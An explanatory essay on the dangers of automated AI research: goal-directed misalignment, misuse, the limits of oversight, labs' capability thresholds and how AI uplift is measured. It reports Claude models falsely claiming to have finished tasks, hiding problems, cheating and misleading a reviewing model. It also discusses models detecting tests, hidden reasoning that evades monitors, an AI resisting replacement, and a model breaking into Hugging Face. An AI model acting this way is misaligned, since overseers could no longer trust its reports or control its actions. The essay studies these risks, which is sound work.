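Developers do try to teach such exceptions, and Barnett and Gillen do not rule them out, but they worry that simple constraints have loopholes. An AI that must never state a falsehood can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. Laws against murder avoid this problem by covering intent and results as well as particular actions. An equally effective constraint on an AI would have to do the same, for example by depending on whether a person's beliefs became less accurate after talking to it. Training would then have to teach the AI to care about the right results, which was the original difficulty.

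One reader of the report said the idea of a goal with a removable filter around it was speculative. The reply included common examples, such as people's unwanted habits and the urge to breathe in while holding one's breath. These examples show that a mind can have this structure, but not how often training produces it. People also keep many constraints for life, including some they would benefit from breaking.

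*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers don't need to build AIs with long-term goals that stay safe however hard the AIs pursue them. It expresses less concern than Eliezer Yudkowsky does about flawed motivations, especially in AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make later ones safe. Barnett and Gillen also say that an AI could do hard tasks while being only approximately goal-directed. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strongly an AI has to pursue an outcome to finish a project like the Manhattan Project, which neither side has measured.

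### What the AI systems of 2026 add

Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and Lean checked it in November 2026. This supports the early steps of the argument, because Claude kept finding new approaches to a goal that specified only an outcome. In early 2024, Barnett and Gillen wrote that language models like GPT-4 often stopped behaving in a goal-directed way when they met novel obstacles. That no longer describes the best models well, at least in mathematics.

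The same proof poses a problem for the later steps of the argument, because the work produced a theorem and no sign of an AI pursuing aims of its own. Gillen can reply that he had already accepted formal proofs as a safe exception. But his and Barnett's list of very large projects includes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If that kind of mathematics is an exception, then a project's size and novelty are not enough to make an AI dangerous, and the argument depends on the varied obstacles a project meets in the real world. No AI has yet done a project that tests this. The lack of a disaster is also weak evidence about what the models would do with more freedom, because Alpöge chose the direction and Lean checked the result.

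Evidence from ordinary use is more worrying. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes long, hard jobs done mainly by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often claimed to have finished when they had not, played down problems, and cheated without saying so. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. When another copy of the model reviewed the work, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced it that everything was fine.

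Redwood Research attributes this behaviour to how hard-to-check tasks are scored in training, where work that looks good can be rewarded as much as work that is good. Barnett and Gillen had listed the same problem. Redwood's post describes the behaviour as a jumble of habits that make the current task look successful, rather than intentional sabotage or a coherent hidden goal. Such habits are very different from a plan for the world in ten years' time. The post argues that they could still end in a takeover if training rewards success over longer and longer periods, so that models learn to tamper with whatever people will later use to judge them.

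The post gives a 70% chance that the problem will shrink greatly within a year on tasks like the ones it describes, but predicts that similar behaviour will persist where work is very hard to check. The results of *Into the Unknown* a few months later fit this fairly well. Claude Opus 5.5 was much more honest than Opus 4.8, but most of its submissions still failed the honesty check.

Other critics doubt that the argument can be tested. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or text to respond to. The five steps are at least specific enough to test in part. They would look much weaker if an AI ran a varied real-world project for a year and kept to its constraints even when breaking them would have helped and nobody was checking.

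Gillen still stands by the argument, but in a later review of the report he writes that he would now put less emphasis on goals and more on the accurate beliefs about the world that some tasks require. He thinks people usually miss that an advanced AI will keep learning and changing as it works, in ways that its training did not determine. If he is right, tests at the end of training are weak evidence of how the AI will behave in the third year of a project.

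### Power in the hands of whoever controls the AI

An AI that obeyed its users perfectly would still give them more power. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers this a more fundamental danger than a machine rebellion. (By ASI, or artificial superintelligence, he means systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world.) He thinks many people dismiss the risk from AI because they find a rebellion implausible, although the power would be just as dangerous in human hands.

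Nielsen starts from the fact that deep knowledge of nature has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and he does not think people could have had the benefits without the weapons. Future discoveries may include what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that such technologies exist, but nobody knows whether it is true. One candidate for such a technology is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Many of the scientists who had been working towards them have publicly stopped.

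If such discoveries exist, AI that speeds up science will reach them sooner. It could also let a small group do what now takes many experts. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects this protection to be unstable, because armies and open-source groups will want models with different limits and removing the limits is cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with dangerous biology.

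Very few people want to destroy the world, but some have tried. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. According to a historian whom Nielsen cites, police found enough sarin in its possession to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence that such groups have lacked.

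However, people who want to build such weapons sometimes lack materials or factories rather than knowledge. Nielsen reports that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed a very simple bomb was possible, but the material for one remains hard to get. Even if an AI did all of the Manhattan Project's research for a terrorist group, the group would still lack the factories. The argument linking this ability to catastrophe is therefore stronger for weapons that need little equipment, and for governments, which already have the factories.

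The danger for governments is that one country gains a lead its rivals cannot close. Suppose one country is a year ahead of another in military research, and AI makes research in both ten times as fast. That one-year lead is now worth ten years of research at the old pace. The country behind may never catch up if the leader uses its advantage to disarm it, and fear of this could push either side to attack first. The lead would be smaller in weapons than in designs, because factories are harder to speed up. In an overview of how people might misuse transformative AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk ranks war as the biggest threat, partly because new technologies have often caused destruction through war.

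Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies have always dealt with new dangers as they appeared, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer, and that they would also have AI to help them. He accepts that this will work well for a while, and a postscript adds a historical version of the argument. People in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if asked to imagine everyone having a thousand times as much destructive power, but institutions improved along with the weapons. He answers that AI could shorten the time institutions have to adapt, and that some weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. This is plausible, but the size of the danger then depends on the speed of progress and on facts about weapons that nobody has discovered yet.

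Nielsen holds the unpopular view that research on making AI obedient reduces the risk of losing control of it but brings the dangerous discoveries closer. Training models on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed as a product, and that success drew enormous sums into the race for stronger AI. Obedience alone would not protect anyone from a user with bad intentions, but people who take Barnett and Gillen's argument seriously will still want AI to be obedient.

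### Research that outruns its safeguards

AI research could also become dangerous if it moves faster than people can adapt. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "adaptation lag" and states that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. In the example from Anthropic's scaling policy, effective compute grows 9-fold in a normal year, so it grows 81-fold in two years. At double the pace, it grows 6,561-fold in the same time. More effective compute does not make a model more dangerous by the same factor, but a safeguard designed for today's models would have to work on very different ones by the time it was ready.

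Governments may fall further behind than developers. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British government institutes tested models only before companies released them, and had no way to monitor companies' internal models. A company could therefore have developed several generations of models before any official saw the first.

Supervising the research is difficult too. Lermen's ten thousand imagined agents would produce a trillion tokens a day. He estimates that a thousand researchers reading for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. If the number of agents grows with the world's computing capacity, that share falls to about a millionth within four years.

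Reading a sample of the agents' documents, as managers do with their staff's work, can reveal common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If people read a random ten-thousandth of the documents, they have a 95% chance of seeing a bad habit that appears in 30,000 of them, but only a 0.01% chance of seeing an act of sabotage that appears in just one.

Other AIs can read the rest and summarise it, as long as people can trust them. Lermen points out that safety research has yet to work out how to produce a trustworthy overseer. People also tend to stop checking a system that has usually been right. One of the better tools today is monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but models do not always write down their real reasoning. Automated researchers might also replace the written reasoning with internal calculations that nobody can read, in order to make models more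 efficient.

Lermen's third worry is that automation will speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. Programs can score code and mathematics, and a model cannot fake a correct answer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix software, the best score rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Honesty is harder to score, partly because models can detect that they are being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model had detected a test, although the model mentioned this in only about 1%.

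The asymmetry is only partial, because progress on some safety problems can also be scored, and Anthropic has already set agents to work on one of them. In April 2026, Redwood Research thought that models' tendency to oversell their work was probably holding back safety research only modestly more than capabilities research, though it expected the gap to widen.

This argument assumes that AI research speeds up a great deal. Shortages of compute, data or new ideas could prevent that, as Lermen acknowledges. The argument also assumes that companies do not wait for the tests to finish. An obedient AI would let them wait, so the argument depends on competition pushing them not to.

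Mistakes would also be easier to reverse with an obedient AI. Lermen fears a failure that nobody can reverse because the AI resists correction and prevents its replacement. An AI would do this only if it had the kind of goals Barnett and Gillen describe. Without such goals, a company that discovered a fault late could usually go back to an older model. Theft is an exception because the company can't recall a stolen model, and Clymer and colleagues warn that one able to do AI research could keep improving under the thief's control.

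### How capable the AI would have to be

Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, makes the general point that different harms need different levels of ability. Mass surveillance would take models only slightly better than those of the time, while mass unemployment would take much better ones. The dangers that follow from research ability differ in the same way:

| Danger | What the AI has to be able to do | Does it need unintended goals? |
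|---|---|---|
| An AI that pursues the wrong outcome | Get through a hard task's varied obstacles with little supervision | Yes |
| A new weapon in the wrong hands | Supply the missing knowledge or skill for one dangerous technology | No |
| A decisive military lead | Speed up whole fields of research and the production that follows | No |
| AI research that people no longer understand | Do most of an AI company's research and engineering | No, but they make it worse |
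| Very rapid self-improvement | Reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, with limited compute and little human help | No |

The last two rows follow Clymer and colleagues, who define a threshold for each. An AI company crosses the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If AI multiplies everyone's effective work by the same factor, this means a labour uplift of more than 2. By Amdahl's law, AI can give that uplift only if it speeds up more than half of the original work. Kwa's estimate of the uplift for Anthropic in July 2026 was about 2.5.

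Clymer and colleagues' second threshold is probably much higher. To cross it, an AI has to improve itself or other AI systems until they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. It has to do this quickly, with less than a hundred times the compute of a frontier training run and help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They say that AI may never cross this threshold, because rapid, low-compute improvement through software alone may be impossible.

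The level of AI ability needed to build weapons is the most disputed. Nielsen assumes superintelligence, but his argument does not require it, since an AI that excelled at one branch of biology and was poor at everything else could be enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk already counts AI-enhanced bioweapons and cyberattacks among the near-term dangers. Carlini, by contrast, says people expect individuals to build bioweapons with AI once models far exceed human ability.

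Barnett and Gillen's argument depends on the broadest ability, because a system with large blind spots could not finish a Manhattan Project. AI research requires much less breadth, since agents can do most of it on computers and check many of the results quickly. An AI might therefore automate AI research well before it could run a large project in the physical world. The gap could be short, though, if the automated research went quickly.

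## How safety frameworks define the threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined a level of research ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Only Anthropic's definition covers research outside AI, but Anthropic tests only AI research. The companies also differ on how large a speed-up should count. Anthropic set its threshold at twice the normal rate of AI progress, while OpenAI set its highest threshold at five times that rate.

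### Anthropic's current wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. A model reaches the threshold if it can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. The Manhattan Project is clearly the kind of work covered, but a model that could only speed up the search for a cancer cure probably would not reach the threshold, however large the speed-up.

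For now, Anthropic tests models only on AI research because it expects AI to be good at this research and finds it easier to assess than other fields. It also thinks faster AI research could quickly lead to all the other dangers in the policy. If AI research is the easiest kind for an AI, a model that can't do it can't do weapons research either, so one test covers every field. But it is uncertain which fields models will master first. In 2026, models settled famous conjectures in mathematics while their papers on open-ended AI questions were still failing. A model could similarly become good at some part of weapons research before it becomes good at AI research, and tests of AI research would miss this.

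Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The cost allowance gives some warning, because a fivefold cost disadvantage would disappear in about 19 months if the compute required for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate Lermen cites. An AI that could do only 95% of the staff's work would not meet the threshold, although by Amdahl's law it could make the work as a whole up to 20 times as fast.

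Such an AI would meet the threshold by a second route, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities (81-fold growth in effective compute in a year that would normally bring 9-fold). The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly have caused much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

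The word "expect" lets Anthropic act before the speed-up happens. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but none for research. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint that only prompted further tests, and added a threshold for AI research. It worried that rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. It also thought that a model able to do AI research might soon automate research in other fields.

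A model could meet the 2024 threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher, or by dramatically speeding up the growth of effective compute. In March 2025 Anthropic split these into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, with different safeguards. A dramatic speed-up meant two years of progress at the average 2018 to 2024 pace within a single year. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year, so effective compute would have to grow roughly 1,000-fold in one year.

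On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, a threshold based on replacing an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling out that level was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote its safety policy and set a much higher threshold, based on replacing a large, top-tier team.

Anthropic kept the old threshold's main safeguard, which required a company whose models had reached AI R&D-4 to argue that the models would not sabotage its work. A separate threshold now covers the risk of sabotage. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, whether or not they can do a researcher's job. Version 3.4 also acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured research thresholds might be sensible, but it does not set any.

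Anthropic has changed the research threshold twice more since February. In April it clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, after readers noticed that the phrase could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. The difference is large, because in the earlier example where labour and compute matter equally, doubling overall progress takes a labour uplift of 9.

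The July change dealt with AI that only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose that, as easy ideas run out, the pace of progress would halve without AI but stays the same with it. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but progress hasn't accelerated. Anthropic decided that this doubling doesn't count, because the slowdown might continue to cancel out AI's contribution, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

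That choice is reasonable if the danger is speed, but less so if the danger is research that people no longer understand, because the company in this example owes half its progress to AI. It would probably have passed the threshold that Clymer and colleagues set, where a company would be hurt more by losing its AI agents than by losing half of its researchers and engineers.

In its changelog, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It gave a sensible reason for each change, but it was revising the definition as its models approached the threshold. Being able to clarify a threshold at that stage also allows a company to move it.

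### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats "AI self-improvement" as one of three categories of dangerous ability. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if AI research is fully automated. The leading indicator of the Critical level is an agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, made in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

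The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches one level if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than it was historically. It reaches the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same total cost. An earlier version gave "2x" as an example of a substantial speed-up and 2020 to 2024 as the baseline, but Google DeepMind later removed both.

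| Threshold | What the AI can do | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Replace all research staff at up to 5 times the cost | Doubles, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Help each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would | No figure |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Outperform human research scientists | 5 times as fast as in 2024, for several months |
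| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | No separate test | Substantially faster than historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | Replace any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | No figure |

On the assumptions of the earlier example, with the usual growth in compute, doubling the pace of overall progress takes a labour uplift of 9, and making it five times as fast takes an uplift of 81. OpenAI's High level is much lower, at an uplift of 2 if an assistant adds as much as a second researcher would. A company could therefore pass OpenAI's High level long before it reaches Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, and reach Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's Critical level of a factor of five.

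OpenAI also intends to build something close to what its Critical level describes. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, puts an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals, along with "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". Because OpenAI is working towards that level, the threshold can only determine which safeguards have to be ready by the time the company reaches it.

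### Choices that every definition has to make

All three companies use both the AI's ability and its effect on progress to define the threshold, because each measure has a weakness. A company can test ability before it uses a model widely, but the tests saturate or leave out much of what makes research hard. The effect on progress is closer to what people worry about, but companies detect it late. If a company needs three months to confirm that it is working at five times its old pace, it makes what used to be 15 months' worth of progress in that time.

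A company may speed up without any help from AI, for example because it doubled its compute and hired more people. Anthropic asks only that automation "plausibly" explain much of a doubling in speed. This is a low standard of proof, but it makes sense for a warning sign because proof might take a long time.

Choosing a baseline is also difficult. OpenAI compares progress with the pace in 2024, which people can in principle agree on because it is fixed and already in the past. But progress may be faster than in 2024 for reasons unrelated to automation. Anthropic compares progress with what it would have been without AI, which is closer to the real question, but nobody can observe that counterfactual. Anthropic also uses a second baseline, the fastest pace it has seen without much AI help, partly to check the first.

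A threshold can be an early warning or the point at which development has to stop. OpenAI treats its High level as a warning and requires strong security once a model reaches it. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind also uses easier tests, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the actual threshold. It reviews the case for safety before large internal deployments as well as public releases.

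Anthropic's threshold is closer to a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as a warning, and finds it plausible that models with a low risk of catastrophe had already crossed it. At that level, Anthropic plans to record and monitor all important AI development work, look for unusual ways to secure its models, test their alignment, and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. It also planned to get better at breaking its own safeguards than the hundreds of people it rewards for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company achieved this in October 2026, ahead of its January deadline.

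Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. A developer at this level should be able to argue strongly that neither top-tier states nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. It should also show that the models have no dangerous goals, while allowing for the possibility that an AI has tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet these standards alone.

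OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that a threshold can still change what a company does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company tightened security and monitoring because preliminary evidence indicated that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the models it watches. The threshold was only part of the reason for these changes, because another OpenAI model had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A threshold also doesn't help if a company misjudges whether a model has reached it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026)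 reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had underestimated it.

### From tripwires to risk reports

The early policies rested on if-then rules, in which a company names an ability in advance and commits to particular safeguards if a model acquires it. Karnofsky called such abilities tripwires, and in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) he proposed criteria for choosing them. A tripwire should correspond to a plausible threat of enormous damage, such as a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. Containing the threat should require difficult safeguards, since easy ones need no advance commitment. The ability should be one that models might acquire fairly soon. Its description should help people design tests that any model with the ability would pass, so that a failure rules the ability out.

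Research automation meets most of these criteria if the arguments about its dangers are even partly right, but it is hard to test for. Anthropic's old checkpoint for autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and the best models' time horizons are now longer than that. Once a model passes such tests, they can no longer show that it is below the threshold, and people have to judge whether it is.

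In October 2024, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It still promised "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The 2026 rewrite of its safety framework dropped that unconditional promise, and Anthropic now relies mainly on risk reports.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it must describe the threats, the evidence about what its models can do, and the safeguards, then argue how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. The report must cover certain models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research on their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August breaks its case about misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also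 includes Claude's review of the assessment.

One argument for this approach is that nobody knew in 2023 which safeguards the models of 2026 would need, so a fixed list can include useless measures and omit necessary ones. Anthropic also argues that a careful company that stops development alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This argument justifies looser commitments only if the company's presence at the frontier reduces risk, which is hard for an interested party to judge.

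Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay. If it has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says it could still pause in that case and would strongly consider doing so.

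A risk report also has no fixed threshold at which its argument must be rejected. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the argument is good enough. If it depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of Anthropic's investors, must also approve the report. The policy requires outside review when a report covers a model past the research threshold and redacts important information, or when the trust requests a review.

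The reviews so far show the method's value and its limits. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the criticism had some effect. A simple if-then rule would have given reviewers no argument to examine. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections several times in the August report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also notes that the trust could have asked for an outside review of that report but did not. METR reviewed part of it anyway.

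### What the law requires

No law in California, New York or the European Union sets a threshold for research automation. California's Senate Bill 53 comes closest to the subject in its rules on models that companies use internally. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. Developers must also follow the framework they publish and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

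This doesn't necessarily make the research thresholds binding. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in a separate compliance framework and calls its scaling policy voluntary. OpenAI (2026) also wrote a separate governance framework for the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. A company could therefore change its research threshold without breaking the law, as long as its legal framework did not depend on that threshold.

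New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, follows California's model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither deadline helps much with research automation, because fast research does not in itself count as an incident.

The European rules refer to the ability more directly. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The code mentions AI that creates or improves other AI by itself in its description of that risk, and it includes automating AI research in its list of relevant abilities. Signatories must define measurable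 levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and estimate when it might get there, but they still choose the levels themselves.

Dario Amodei wants legislation to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes five elements for an American law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a limit needs a measure of speed that companies and regulators can agree on, and OpenAI proposed a measure in the same month.

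### Capping ability by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but does not specify the limit or what would count as passing.

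OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a common yardstick, to be combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

A model that assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three correct tokens has a perplexity of 64^(1/3), or 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

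One advantage of perplexity as a limit is that a company can measure it early, before reinforcement learning has turned the model into an agent that could do research. It also doesn't saturate the way a test with a maximum score does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one such limit and thanks OpenAI for publishing its figures, which help competitors see how far ahead OpenAI is.

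Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures, but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because reinforcement learning comes later and teaches them, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. He adds that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover.

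Kaplan's objections are especially serious for research automation. Two models with the same perplexity could differ enormously in how well they run experiments, and a company held back by the cap would have a strong incentive to improve the abilities that perplexity doesn't measure. Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies because it depends on token length. If two models predict the same text equally well but the second model's tokens are twice as long, the first could have a perplexity of 4 and the second 16. Companies would have to agree on a text, measure predictions per character, and keep the text secret so that models couldn't learn it in training.

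## Whether AI research has passed the threshold

In autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about 12 times as fast, and its engineers merged more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, but its models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. Only the third figure measures that pace, and it is the hardest of the three to determine.

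### What staff say about their own speed

The simplest way to find out how much AI helps is to ask its users. In a forum post, wunan quotes a summary of an Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes with a new model. Heavy users at the company had reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. A few high answers can raise the mean this far above the median. If nine users answer 2 and a tenth answers 12, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.

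In spring 2026, staff who used Claude Mythos Preview estimated their uplift at about 4. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the figure was 12 by October. The second figure came from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

It is unclear what these numbers mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one strict reading of an uplift of 4, in which Anthropic would be equally happy if it lost all AI assistance but every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was worth that much to Anthropic at the time. Survey respondents may instead be thinking of one task that used to take four hours, or counting work they would not have bothered to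 do without AI.

People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer with AI, so they had overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.19/0.80, or about 1.5.

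The slowdown result is now out of date, because the trial used tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it, and randomised trials can then show less about the tasks where it helps most.

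Surveys are easier to run. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work. With 349 people, the random error is about a fifth of what it would be with 16. But a larger sample doesn't correct a tendency to overestimate that most respondents share.

If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed in October by the same factor of 1.5, their real uplift would be about 8. That is close to the figure of around 10 that Cotra inferred from the pace of progress. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody has measured how much people misjudge their speedup from the models of late 2026.

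### Merged code per engineer

Anthropic counts merged code automatically, so this measure does not depend on anyone's impression. The company reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter of 2026 but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the code. Tom's Hardware points out that the figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. The planned share sale gave Anthropic a reason to look productive.

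Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) describes a securities filing in which Anthropic reported that each engineer's daily code in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. That is about five times the previous quarter's figure, although the baselines differ slightly. Kwa's simplest formula, which takes the square root of the increase, would now give a labour uplift of 6.7 instead of 2.8.

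That formula assumes that researchers write code only when it is worth their time. The assumption was reasonable when a person had to supervise each piece of code. But an agent that works alone for hours takes almost no human time, so engineers have less reason to ask whether the code is worth having. A mechanical translation like the port of Bun can add hundreds of thousands of lines while barely changing what the program does.

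The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, the remaining 10% would still be 4.5 times everything an engineer produced in 2024, and people are very unlikely to be typing that much more by hand. Either Claude's true share is well above 90%, or some of the remaining code comes from tools that weren't counted.

Anthropic has also published results on the quality of Claude's coding. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another internal test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These gains are large, but they come from a task with an exact score and quick feedback,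 which most of a research project lacks.

### How much of the work Claude leads

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed three measurements that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its compute.

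IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes an automation index that Anthropic built. Anthropic sampled records of its work from July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents, and extracted about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude rater assigned each a level of automation. The levels come from Epoch AI, a research group, and run from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

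By this index, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above. No category had reached AL5.

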